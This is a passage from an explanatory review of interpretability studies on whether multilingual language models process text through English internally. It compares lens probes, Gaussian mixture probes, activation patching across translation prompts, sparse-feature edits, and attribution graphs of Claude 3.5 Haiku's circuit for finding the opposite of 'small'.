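$$\alpha h_{\text{nl}} + (1-\alpha)h_{\text{en}} = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)h_{\text{English}}.$$

The Ottawa part keeps its full size at every value of $\alpha$. For most models, accuracy on such mixtures lay between the accuracies for the two languages, and only the language of the answer changed. This supports the idea that facts are shared across languages. All four models were most likely to answer in English. The researchers read this as further evidence of an English-centred space, but a preference for English in the last layers alone could produce the same bias.

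### Models with a different language mix

In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to the smaller Aya-23-8B and to two models built around one language, Llama 3.1-8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B. When Llama translated English words into Chinese, English had the highest probability until the final layers. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, a version of Llama-2 with further training on Chinese, Chinese had the highest probability through most layers. Aya gave probability to several languages in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target.

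The researchers take the Japanese as a sign that Aya draws on related languages, but shared writing may account for part of it. The Chinese word for "heart", 心脏, and the Japanese one, 心臓, begin with the same character, and a lens that reads only the start of a word can't separate them. The team's word lists reduce such overlaps but are unlikely to remove them all. English was still the strongest language in Aya's middle layers, though the input in this task was also in English.

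Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, read whole words from the middle layers during longer answers. They found an English bias through the early and middle layers of Qwen-3-32B, but none in BLOOM, an open multilingual model. BLOOM is a poor counterexample, though, because it got only 15.83 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right when the prompts were in one language, compared with 51.77 per cent for Qwen. It is also one of the models for which Belrose and colleagues could not get plausible predictions from the logit lens.

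### Three probes on the same hidden states

All of these readings rely on the unembedding. Bayazit and colleagues tested how much the choice of probe matters by applying three probes (the logit lens, the tuned lens and a Gaussian mixture model) to the same states in up to 12 models and 27 languages.

A Gaussian is a bell curve, and in many dimensions it becomes a cloud with a centre and a certain spread in each direction. A Gaussian mixture model describes data as several such clouds that may overlap. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, proposed this approach to test whether models understand other languages through an implicit translation into the one they saw most in training. In the version that Bayazit and colleagues used, each language has one cloud per layer. They ran a model on at most 100 texts in each language, compressed the hidden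 states to the directions that hold 98 per cent of the variance, and recorded the mean $\mu_\ell$ and the spread $\Sigma_\ell$ for each language $\ell$. A new state $h$ then gets the probabilities

$$q(\ell) = \frac{\mathcal N(h;\mu_\ell,\Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_{k}\mathcal N(h;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)},$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the height of a language's cloud at $h$. The unembedding plays no part in this.

The probabilities can overstate certainty because the researchers treated the directions as independent and multiplied the evidence from each one. If 100 directions each favour French over English by a factor of 1.05, the combined factor is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131, and French gets a probability of more than 99 per cent.

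For free text, the researchers also needed to identify the language of the two lenses' output. They generated short continuations from the middle layers and ran them through GlotLID, a language identification program. They took the states from the midpoint of each prompt and averaged over five positions.

Each probe gives a distribution $q$ over the candidate languages, and the researchers compared these distributions with four measures. Entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads, and dominance is the probability of the top language:

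$$H = -\sum_{\ell} q(\ell)\log q(\ell), \qquad D = \max_{\ell} q(\ell).$$

The pivot rate is the fraction of prompts whose top language is not the task language. Agreement is the fraction of prompts for which two probes give the same top language.

Take a French prompt with French, Turkish and English as the candidates, and suppose two probes return these invented values:

| | French | Turkish | English | Entropy | Dominance |
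|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.30 bits | 0.6 |
| Mixture model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.16 bits | 0.7 |

An even spread over three languages would have an entropy of 1.58 bits. The two rows have similar entropy and dominance but different top languages, so the prompt counts as a pivot for the logit lens but not for the mixture model. It also counts as a disagreement between the two methods. If the logit lens ranked English first on three of four French prompts and French first on the other, while the mixture model ranked French first on all four, the pivot rate would be 75 per cent for the logit lens and 0 per cent for the mixture model. The two methods would agree on 25 per cent of the prompts.

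Pivot rates from different studies are hard to compare. Bayazit and colleagues found higher rates with 21 candidate languages than with nine, as expected, since more candidates give more chances of a mismatch. Studies also name their measures differently. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), "dominance" is the share of tokens that fit some other language's cloud better than their own, which is closer to a pivot rate. That paper also keeps the correlations between directions when it fits the clouds. The "anisotropy" in its title is the tendency of hidden states to cluster in a narrow range of directions.

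### Llama-2, Aya-23 and Apertus

The researchers ranked their models by accuracy on INCLUDE, a set of exam questions in many languages. Three models of similar size represent different degrees of multilingual ability. Apertus, the strongest of them, is an open model from Switzerland. The readings for translation come from tasks with no English in the prompt or the answer:

| | Llama-2-7B | Aya-23-8B | Apertus-8B |
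|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on INCLUDE | 27.7% | 40.1% | 53.1% |
| English under the logit lens, in translation | often high | weaker | weaker still |
| Pivots under the mixture model | to English and other languages | a marked but temporary rise towards English | almost all to languages other than English |
| Dominance under the mixture model | drops early, then recovers | drops early, then recovers | low until a late rise |

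In translation, the target language also rose earlier in Apertus than in the other two models. All three gave a clearer signal when copying a word than when finding it from a description.

The probes' results differed most on free text. The plain logit lens gave English considerably more probability than it had in the tasks with known answers. On the same exam questions, the mixture model gave less to English and more to the prompt's language, especially between 50 and 75 per cent of the way up the layers. The gap between these two probes was widest for models of middling multilingual ability such as Llama-3.1-8B, where English was still strong under the logit lens while the mixture model already favoured the prompt's language. The tuned lens also favoured the prompt's language. For a given model and probe, the curves had similar shapes for science, social science and humanities questions,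 and instruction tuning hardly moved them towards English.

On average, the two approaches agreed most closely for Apertus, where both gave little probability to English and a good deal to the prompt's language in late layers. But even for Apertus, the mixture model sometimes gave a third language more probability than the prompt's language. The averages can agree even when the top languages for individual prompts differ.

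The probe results for Llama-2 on these questions call for some caution. Its accuracy was barely above the 26.2 per cent of GPT-2, a far weaker model, so the probes were measuring how Llama-2 processes questions it mostly gets wrong.

### Changes during training

Two of the model families, Apertus and OLMo-2, come with copies saved during training. Bayazit and colleagues compared ten copies of each, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. They counted only confident pivots, where a language other than the prompt's had a probability of at least 0.6, because tiny differences can decide which language ranks first when the probabilities are nearly even.

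OLMo-2, which was trained mainly on English, had high dominance under the mixture model from the earliest checkpoint, so its languages occupied separate regions almost from the start. Dominance under the logit lens settled over the first 20 to 30 per cent of training. Confident pivots were rare under the mixture model but moderately common under the logit lens, where they slowly increased. In Apertus, both probes showed a sharp change between roughly 20 and 40 per cent of training, after which dominance in the late layers reached about 0.9. Most of the changes in both models were in late layers.

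The probes chose the same top language on few prompts at every stage of training, and on especially few in Apertus. In OLMo-2, their signals also developed at different times, which would be strange if both measured a single internal language.

### From decoding as English to working in English

The claim that English words are easy to decode from the middle layers holds up well for English-heavy models, both on single words and on free text, and across models from several developers. But this result depends on both the states and the unembedding. If the stronger claim were true, that French text turns into English inside the model, we would expect French states to resemble the states of English text. In OLMo-2 they mostly do not. Its French states stay in a French region through nearly all the layers, even though the logit lens has an English bias.

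A defender of the English reading can discount tuned-lens results, because the lens is trained to match the model's final output, which can hide an English stage. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason, and Bayazit and colleagues accept the objection. Bayazit and colleagues trained their lens on equal amounts of text in 27 languages, but the problem remains because the final output for a French text is still French.

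The mixture model has a less obvious bias in the same direction. Its French cloud consists of the states French text produces at that layer, even if the language model has already translated them into English. Suppose a language model translated French fully into English by layer 20 but kept one coordinate that marks French as the language to answer in. French texts average 0.5 on this coordinate and English texts average 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, with no other difference between the two languages. A state with the value 0.5 is then $e^{12.5}$, or about 268,000, times as likely under the French cloud as under the English one, so the mixture model would label it French with near certainty. If the coordinate is at right angles to the rows of the unembedding, the logit lens would still show English words. OLMo-2's separate regions are therefore compatible with an English stage,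 provided the model also retains information about the original language.

This bias makes the rise in English under the mixture model for Aya-23 more interesting, because the unembedding can't have caused it. At those layers, states from other languages fit the English cloud better than their own. This is probably the best evidence for English that doesn't depend on decoding. However, the researchers fitted the clouds on ordinary sentences and then applied them to exam questions. An unusual state can fall outside every cloud, and the widest cloud then tends to fit it best. The English cloud may have been the widest.

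Supporters of the English reading can also point to how predictions develop from layer to layer. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that this development is very similar across languages and broadly in line with English, and they suggest an English-centred path. But a path through shared concepts would produce the same similarity, since English would follow it too. In *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues start from the view that middle-layer states align with English and propose that a small set of dimensions controls the switch to the target language. If so few dimensions are enough, most of the state stays the same through the switch, which fits a concept plus a language setting better than a full translation.

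Schut and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile their results with those of Wendler and colleagues. A model may hold several representations of a concept and use only some of them when it writes, or single-word tasks and free text may use different processes. Bayazit and colleagues take no position on what the model uses, and they say their results can't show which probe is right. They compared only one kind of geometric probe with the lenses, mostly in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and did not intervene on the hidden states.

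The evidence so far makes a complete, literal translation into English unlikely, mainly because the steering vectors differ by language and the size of the English signal depends heavily on the probe and the model. It is still unclear whether the shared part of the computation leans towards English or only appears to when decoded. Dumas and colleagues investigated this question by copying hidden states between prompts.

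## Copying hidden states between translation prompts

The logit lens only reads hidden states, so it can't show whether later layers use the English-looking ones it finds. Activation patching can test this because it changes a state, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains for non-experts. Translation prompts suit patching well because two prompts can differ in both the word to translate and the language of the answer. After a state is copied from one prompt to the other, the model could give either word in either language, and which of these four answers it gives shows what the later layers used from the copied state.

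### From "Buch" to "limone"

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment on Llama-2-7B in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, a later version of *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* Their source prompt lists five German words with Italian translations, followed by "Buch" ("book") for the model to translate, so the right answer is "libro". Their target prompt has the same layout but goes from French to Chinese, and the word to translate is "citron" ("lemon"), which is 柠檬 in Chinese.

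Both prompts end with an opening quotation mark. The researchers copied the hidden state at that mark after one layer from the source run into the target run, then recorded the probabilities of all four combinations of concept and language. They repeated this at every layer for 200 pairs of prompts. To avoid missing synonyms, they counted every translation listed in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary.

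| Layer of the copy | Leading answer | Concept comes from | Language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon, Chinese) | target prompt | target prompt |
| 12–16 | limone (lemon, Italian) | target prompt | source prompt |
| 17–31 | libro (book, Italian) | source prompt | source prompt |

The copy replaces the state at only one position, so later layers can still use attention to fetch information from the rest of the target prompt. The answer therefore combines information already in the copied state with information fetched later from the target prompt. "Limone" (Italian for "lemon") is the most informative answer because it is not the correct answer to either prompt. It suggests that the state contains the instruction to answer in Italian by layer 12, that later layers don't change this instruction, and that the concept is added only around layer 16.

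Below layer 12, the state at the quotation mark seems to contain no information about the specific translation. The researchers copied states from prompts that paired random words in random languages, which gives the model an impossible task. The model still translated "citron" correctly when the copied state came from layers 0 to 11. States copied from a prompt with no examples harmed the translation from layer 4 onwards. When the random prompts used @ signs instead of quotation marks, the copied states harmed the translation in the first few layers but had very little effect in layers 5 to 11. In those later layers, the state apparently marks where the answer goes, whichever symbol is there.

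The stage in which the model outputs "limone" was less pronounced in Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5-7B. Those models may determine the language and the concept in overlapping layers.

### Averaging one concept over five languages

These results fit two accounts of translation. A model might represent the concept of a book independently of any language, and then need one procedure per output language to put it into words. Or it might only represent "book in German" and "book in French", and need a separate procedure for each pair of input and output languages, which for ten languages would mean 90 procedures instead of ten.

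On either account, an experimenter should be able to get the Chinese word for "book" out of the French-to-Chinese prompt. To do so, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch from the quotation mark to the last token of the word to translate, replacing the state of "citron" with the state of "Buch". The concept reaches the quotation mark over several layers, so they replaced the word's state at the chosen layer and every layer above it. The model then gave the Chinese word for "book", as long as the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier. Together with the "limone" result, this means an experimenter can change either the language or the concept without changing the other. Neither should work if processing is fully separate.

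To decide between the two accounts, the researchers built five source prompts for each concept. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They averaged the five states of the word and put the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. Suppose that each state is the sum of a concept $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$. Then

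$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}.$$

If five languages share one vector for "book", averaging their hidden states keeps that vector at full size while the language-specific parts partly cancel. If those parts all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, their average has length $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. But if each language has its own unrelated vector for "book", each one enters the average at a fifth of its strength, and the mixture resembles none of them. A model with language-independent concepts should therefore still produce the Chinese word for "book", while one with language-specific concepts should do worse.

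The probability of the Chinese word went up. Averaging five different German-to-Italian prompts for the same word did not produce this gain, so the variety of languages must matter. The researchers compare the effect to a majority vote, in which languages whose words clearly identify the concept for the model make up for those whose words don't. They found the same improvement in Llama-2-70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5-7B and Aya-23-8B.

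To test more than single-word translation, the researchers also put averaged states into a prompt for dictionary definitions, and Llama-2-7B generated definitions of the inserted concept in English, Chinese and French. By an automatic measure of similarity, these were about as close to BabelNet's definitions as those it generated when the prompt contained the word itself, or slightly closer. This makes it unlikely that the averaged state affects only the first token of the answer.

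However, some of the improvement in translation comes from choosing a different sense of a word, or from translating a word instead of copying it, and not from better translation. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging test with 398 nouns on 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. For most language pairs, patching was at least as accurate as ordinary translation from early in training. Native speakers then examined the answers. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and patching changed the model's answer from "avocado" to the expected "attorney". Averaging over many languages removes a double meaning that exists only in French. In another case, the unpatched model copied the French word "tour" as if it were English, while the patched model gave "tower". For rare words, patching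 made translations from French and Spanish into English worse.

### Does the average rule out English?

The experiment is evidence against separate processing and pair-by-pair translation, but it doesn't distinguish a shared concept from an English pivot. Although neither the five source prompts nor the target prompt contained English, Llama-2 could have turned each of the five source words into the English "book". The five states would then match just as closely, and their average would work just as well.

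Körner and colleagues also patched in states from a prompt for copying an English word, which should be an ideal source if the shared representation is English. When the target language was Chinese or Russian, these states did no better than averages of states from other languages, and sometimes did worse. This is only mild evidence for concepts that don't depend on English, because the English state came from one language pair, while the others were averaged over dozens of pairs, which removed more noise.

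*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence, from whole sentences, that models process language and meaning partly separately. It examined attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention step of each layer. The study gave models five example translations, then spoiled them by using either correct translations into a jumble of other languages or sentences in the right language that were unrelated to the originals. Patching one head at a time showed which heads could repair each kind of damage. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5 per cent of heads for language and the top 5 per cent for meaning had a Jaccard index of 0.13, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both sets. Each set therefore shared about 23 per cent of its heads with the other, compared with about 5 per cent for two random sets, so the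 separation is substantial but incomplete. The vectors that carried meaning also worked in other translation directions with little loss of quality.

### Good and bad translations of the same sentence

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) caution in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching results can be subtle to interpret. Shenbin Qian and Yves Scherrer, in *Language Defaults Before Content*, compare several kinds of copy to find out which information in the copied state causes the effect.

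The researchers tested sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. Most came from FLORES+, a collection of the same texts in many languages. For one comparison, they chose 550 sentences that Gemma-3-4B translated badly from Kashmiri into English (below 0.5 on an automatic quality scale from 0 to 1) but well from Hindi into English (at least 0.9). They then copied the hidden state at the last token of the Hindi prompt, the colon after the name of the target language, into the model's run on the Kashmiri prompt. They did this at one layer at a time and only while the model chose its first output token.

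They built 22 such comparisons. In seven, the good and bad directions have the same target language, so copying a hidden state can affect only the quality of the translation, not its language. Nine have the same source language but different target languages, which isolates the choice of language. The other six differ in both.

What the researchers put into the bad run is called the donor, and they used four:

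| Donor | What goes into the bad run |
|---|---|
| Matched | the good run's state for the same sentence |
| Shuffled | the good run's state for a different sentence |
| Mean | the average state of all the good runs |
| Mean difference | the bad run's own state plus the average difference between good and bad runs |

If the shuffled donor works as well as the matched one, the content of the sentence can't be the cause. The shuffled donor carries content from another sentence, which might interfere. The mean donor avoids this because it is the same vector for every sentence. Averaging shortens a vector, so the researchers rescaled the mean donor to the usual length to rule out a weak signal as the cause of any failure.

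All three of these donors wipe out the bad run's state, and an improvement might come from the removal of something harmful. The mean difference leaves that state in place and adds

$$\delta = \bar h_{\text{good}} - \bar h_{\text{bad}},$$

where the bars denote averages over all the sentences in a comparison. If adding $\delta$ has the same effect as replacing the state, then neither the removal nor the details of any one sentence are necessary, and a single direction is enough.

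### Gemma-3-4B, layer by layer

Gemma-3-4B is a Google model with 34 layers. In six of the comparisons, the good run translates into English and the bad run into another language. Copies from below layer 15 had almost no effect on these. The following table gives the gain when the researchers scored the output against the correct English translation with chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words from 0 to 100:

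| Donor | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Most outputs switched to English whichever donor the researchers used (68 to 94 per cent, depending on the comparison), so the switch does not depend on content.

Qian and Scherrer call this a default English signal. However, the good prompts asked for English, so a state that encoded whichever language was requested would have the same effect. Their argument therefore depends on the other comparisons. Donors from prompts that asked for Chinese, Hindi or Russian mostly did not switch the output until layers 22 to 24, although German behaved like English in the one comparison with a German donor. The lens also showed English function words in the middle layers when the target was Nynorsk, and Lindsey and colleagues likewise infer that English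 is the default output in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Still, the patching results alone would also fit a model that has no default and encodes a request for English in earlier layers than a request for Chinese.

The content of the copied state begins to affect the score at layer 17. In the seven comparisons with a shared target language, the matched and shuffled donors differed by less than half a point at layer 16. At layer 17, the matched donor raised the score by 1.79 points and the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.35. The gain is small because the output was already in the right language. The loss is evidence that the state carries its sentence's content, because content from the wrong sentence should lower the score.

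The researchers found the same layer with Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test in 122 languages with four options per question. They chose questions that the model answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another, then copied the state at the end of the prompt. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled donor, it levelled off at 0.26, about the same as guessing. The jump is much clearer than in translation, but the copied state may hold only the answer's letter, since the options are labelled A to D in every language. If so, the experiment shows at which layer the answer reaches the last position, but gives little evidence about whether the meaning of the passage is independent of language.

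The evidence for the final stage, in which the model settles on a specific language other than English, is weaker. Copying hidden states from an English-to-Chinese prompt into an English-to-Khmer prompt switched up to 44 per cent of the outputs to Chinese. The figure was 12 per cent for a switch from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8 per cent from Ukrainian to Russian. The evidence for placing this stage at layer 24 therefore comes largely from the logit lens. When Gemma translated from English into Russian, Cyrillic tokens had 5 to 10 per cent of the probability up to layer 23, 38 per cent at layer 24 and 97 per cent at layer 33.

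### Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B

The researchers repeated the procedure on two other models and found the same order:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Belebele accuracy at the last layer, matched donor | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
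| Belebele accuracy at the last layer, shuffled donor | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

In Llama, the stages are harder to separate. The switch to English happens gradually over layers 10 to 13. At layer 13, the matched donor already leads the shuffled one by a small but statistically significant 0.74 points. That is only 1.6 per cent of the total effect at that layer, compared with 13 per cent at layer 14, so most of the content still seems to arrive after the switch. All three are base models, without the instruction tuning that chat models receive, and none has more than 9 billion parameters.

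### One direction, but no short list of features

Because the mean difference works as well as a full replacement, the switch to English behaves like a single direction. Qian and Scherrer expected that a sparse autoencoder might break this direction down into a few features with recognisable meanings. They used one with about 262,000 features and measured how much of the direction's squared length the 50 most relevant features accounted for. The share was 80 per cent at layer 13 and 76 per cent at layer 17, but only 48 per cent at layer 15 and 54 per cent at layer 16, the layers where the direction changes the output.

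A direction that an experimenter can add as a single vector may still have no short description in terms of features. For example, if it were the sum of 200 features of equal length, all at right angles to one another, any 50 of them would account for only a quarter of its squared length.

The researchers also tried to switch the output to English by editing features directly. They chose three to seven features per layer after checking by hand that each responded to the right language. Then they removed the features for the bad run's language, added those for English, or did both. The share of English outputs stayed at its unpatched level of 0 to 5 per cent, whereas patching with the matched, mean and mean-difference donors raised it to between 76 and 97 per cent. Using up to 100 features, quadrupling the strength and using a smaller dictionary made no difference.

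This is surprising, since single features have controlled output language in other studies. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), Chou, Liu and colleagues changed one feature in Gemma-2 models and switched the continuation of English prompts to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French in up to 90 per cent of cases. The change worked best in the middle to late layers. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a feature whose removal made the model stop translating and write assistant-style replies in English. This effect was much stronger in Gemma 2 than in Gemma 3, so the model generation may partly explain why the results differ. The task may explain more, because Chou and colleagues steered free continuations away from English, while Qian and Scherrer changed one position in a translation prompt that contained five examples in another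 language.

The dictionary could also be part of the problem. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English text represent other languages weakly. That can't be the whole explanation here, because 50 features from the same family of dictionaries accounted for 91 to 95 per cent of the direction that separates Nynorsk from Swedish, or Ukrainian from Russian, at layers 24 and 25. Changing those features did not switch the language either, but the matched donor hardly switched it, so there was little effect to reproduce.

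Sentence-specific features become useful for content at layer 17, which is also where content starts according to the donor comparison. When the researchers removed these features from the matched donor, its score rose by 4.6 points at layer 16 but fell by 3.6 points at layer 17 and by 18.5 points at layer 28.

The English signal could also lie in the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. For Gemma, this reconstruction error was 4 to 10 per cent of the state's length. For Qwen it was 27 to 55 per cent, so the failure of sparse features in that model is hard to interpret. For Llama it was up to 74 per cent, and the researchers did not run the test. The negative result applies to the dictionaries they tried and does not show that a sparse description is impossible.

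### When does a model settle the language?

Dumas and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, the last position receives the language of the answer before it receives the concept. Qian and Scherrer found the same order for English but the reverse for most other languages. The choice of languages may explain some of the conflict. Dumas and colleagues copied states from prompts that asked for Italian, which may behave as German and English did in Qian and Scherrer's later experiment.

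That explanation does not cover every result. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) repeated the patching with phrases whose word order differs between languages. One example copied hidden states from a prompt for "red chair" in Dutch (*rode stoel*) into a prompt for "green car" in French (*voiture verte*). In Llama 3 8B, copying at layer 14 changed the next word from *voiture* to *verte*, so the model put the adjective first, as in Dutch, but still wrote French. Copying at layer 17 produced *groene*, the Dutch for "green", and copying at layer 19 produced *rode*. On average, the language changed at an earlier layer than the content in all three models and all three sets of phrases, one of which included Chinese, Russian, Japanese and Turkish. So languages other than English can also appear before the content.

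The difference in measurements probably matters more. Dumas and colleagues recorded the probability of the next token, while Qian and Scherrer had the model write a whole sentence and counted characters found in only one of the two languages. A copied state might make one Italian word likely without keeping the rest of the sentence in Italian. The two papers also differ partly in what they mean by settling the language. Patching shows that the state at layer 12 of Llama-2-7B already holds an instruction about the output language, but the lens doesn't show Chinese words clearly until the last five layers of the same model. The instruction to use a language can therefore be present long before the state looks like a word of that language, and only patching detects it.

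In factual questions, as in translation, the language comes before the answer. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, copied the last token's state from English prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" into prompts in other languages. In the two decoder-only models they tested, the relation ("capital of") transferred first, then the language and then the answer. They interpret the state as a function that the model applies to the subject of the sentence. In a translation prompt, the function is "put this into Italian", so there is no separate relation to transfer before the language.

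### What one position can show

Like the lens readings of Llama-2, these layer numbers describe only the end of the prompt, and the model may have computed the information earlier at another position. In Dumas and colleagues' experiments, for example, the concept reaches the quotation mark only around layer 16, when the model has largely finished copying it from the word's position. Layer 17 in Gemma may similarly be where the last token receives information that earlier tokens have held for some layers.

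Each of Qian and Scherrer's patches changes one hidden state, out of 10,200 for a 300-token prompt in a 34-layer model. When they tried to turn Ukrainian into Russian, the five Ukrainian examples and the word "Ukrainian" stayed in the prompt and could influence every token the model wrote. The low success rate may mean that the model distinguishes such close languages mainly at those other positions, or that it spreads the distinction over several layers. Testing this would require patching several positions and layers together.

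## Claude 3.5 Haiku: the opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, produces the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They then tested their findings by editing a few groups of features, a narrower change than copying a whole hidden state.

### The steps from "petit" to "grand"

The researchers drew an attribution graph for each prompt and manually grouped features with related meanings. The three graphs were very similar. In each, the researchers could distinguish an operation (finding an opposite), an operand ("small") and a language.

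The French prompt is *Le contraire de "petit" est "*. The model reads "contraire" as several tokens, which together activate abstract features that also respond in other languages. At "petit", early features respond to the size the word describes. The remaining steps happen at the last token, the opening quotation mark. Antonym features become active there in the middle layers, and through their influence the "small" features at "petit" activate "large" features at the quotation mark. Other features at the quotation mark indicate that the text is French, some by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text and others by responding to the beginning of a French document. Together with the "large" features, they activate features that favour the French word for "large", and the model answers "grand".

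| Step | Where it happens | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the language | first few layers, last token | separate for each language |
| Representing "small" | early layers, on "small", "petit" or 小 | shared |
| Representing "opposite" | middle layers, last token | shared |
| Representing "large" | after the antonym features, last token | shared |
| Choosing the word | towards the output, last token | separate for each language |

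The separate features still have matching roles. For example, the feature for an opening quotation mark in French text has counterparts in the English and Chinese circuits.

Anthropic takes shared features like these as a sign of a universal "language of thought", though the overlap in this example is only partial. The groups that the researchers labelled multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning, which removes features with little influence on the answer. The model therefore activates mostly the same multilingual features on the three prompts but does not rely on them equally. These counts don't measure how much of the model the languages share, because the researchers chose the 27 features for their role in this one task. They estimated the overall share separately, by comparing the features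 active on translated paragraphs.

The count of 10 may be too low, because a large transcoder often splits one concept into many narrow features. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No single feature was active on all twelve. If one English word can be split this way, the French and Chinese circuits could easily use different features for the same concept of "large".

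### Replacing the operation, the operand and the language

The researchers suppressed a feature by setting its activation to a negative multiple of its original value, and brought in a feature from another prompt by setting its activation to a multiple of its value on that prompt. They settled the labels and groups before measuring any effects.

The researchers first changed the operation from antonym to synonym. The English prompt *A synonym of "small" is "* activates synonym features at the same depth as the antonym features. In each of the three languages, the researchers suppressed the antonym features at the last token and activated the synonym features from the English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. The "large" features became weaker, as expected from the graph, and the features earlier in the circuit did not change.

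This edit set the synonym features to 6 times their activation on their original prompt. It began to work at about 4 times, with a similar threshold in all three languages. If the synonym features were specific to English, the threshold should have been higher in French and Chinese.

Every synonym feature reads from a direction somewhat similar to that of every antonym feature, and no synonym-antonym pair writes in strongly opposed directions. Suppressing the antonym features is therefore not the same as activating the synonym features, and the edit needed both.

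To change the operand, the researchers edited early features on the word itself. They ran the English prompt with "hot" in place of "small" and found features that represent heat. When they substituted these for the size features on "small", "petit" or 小, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt. Given the French prompt, which still contained "petit", the model answered with a French word for "cold". Many other features seemed to respond only to the words "small" and "hot". The researchers chose the size and heat features because they had the most influence on the answer.

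To change the language, the researchers edited the first few layers at the last token, replacing the features that detect one language with those that detect another. The model then gave the opposite of "small" in the new language, even though the prompt was still in the original one. The prompt was a single short sentence, so it had far less text to keep the model in the original language than the translation prompts on which Qian and Scherrer's feature edits failed.

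The synonym and heat features both came from English prompts, yet the model used the new operation or operand in French and Chinese too, and still answered in the language of the prompt. If the model processed each language separately, features from English should not have worked in the other two.

Like the patches between translation prompts, the edits are much weaker evidence against an English pivot. If the model had already turned "petit" into "small" during a French run, features from an English prompt would fit that run too. Features from a Chinese prompt would also be English by that stage, so using them wouldn't solve the problem. The shared features respond to text in many languages, but this doesn't strengthen the evidence, because under a complete pivot a feature for the English word "small" would also respond to "petit".

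### How "small" becomes "large"

The graphs leave out an important part of the circuit. The antonym features affect "large" mainly by changing which tokens the model attends to, and an attribution graph treats the attention pattern as fixed. The graph shows that information about "small" reaches the last token and that "large" appears there, but not how the antonym features reverse the meaning. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a concrete counterexample to their method.

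They suspected that some attention heads reverse the meaning of a word as they copy it. There was earlier evidence for such heads. A post on the forum LessWrong, *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, reports heads in models of various sizes and designs that turn "hot" into "cold" and "north" into "south". The post looks for them in the matrix that a head applies to whatever it copies. Suppose this matrix $M$ turns the vector for "hot" into the vector for "cold" and the other way round. Then

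$$M(\text{hot} - \text{cold}) = \text{cold} - \text{hot} = -(\text{hot} - \text{cold}),$$

so $M$ reverses the direction that separates the two words. In mathematical terms, that direction is an eigenvector of $M$ with an eigenvalue of −1. A researcher can look for negative eigenvalues like this one without running the model on any text.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to the French prompt with a method that covers attention. A head at one position gives every earlier position a score, and it attends most to the positions with the highest scores. The score depends on the hidden states at both positions, so it can be written as a sum over pairs of features:

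$$s = x_q^{\top} W x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \, f_i^{\top} W g_j + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

Here $x_q$ is the state at the position that attends, with features $f_i$ at activations $a_i$. The state at the earlier position is $x_k$, with features $g_j$ at activations $b_j$, and $W$ is the head's matrix. Suppose an "opposite" feature at the quotation mark has activation 2, a feature on "petit" has activation 3, and $f^{\top}Wg$ for this pair is 0.5. The pair then adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the head's score for attending to "petit". If a researcher sets the "opposite" feature to zero, the pair adds nothing to that score.

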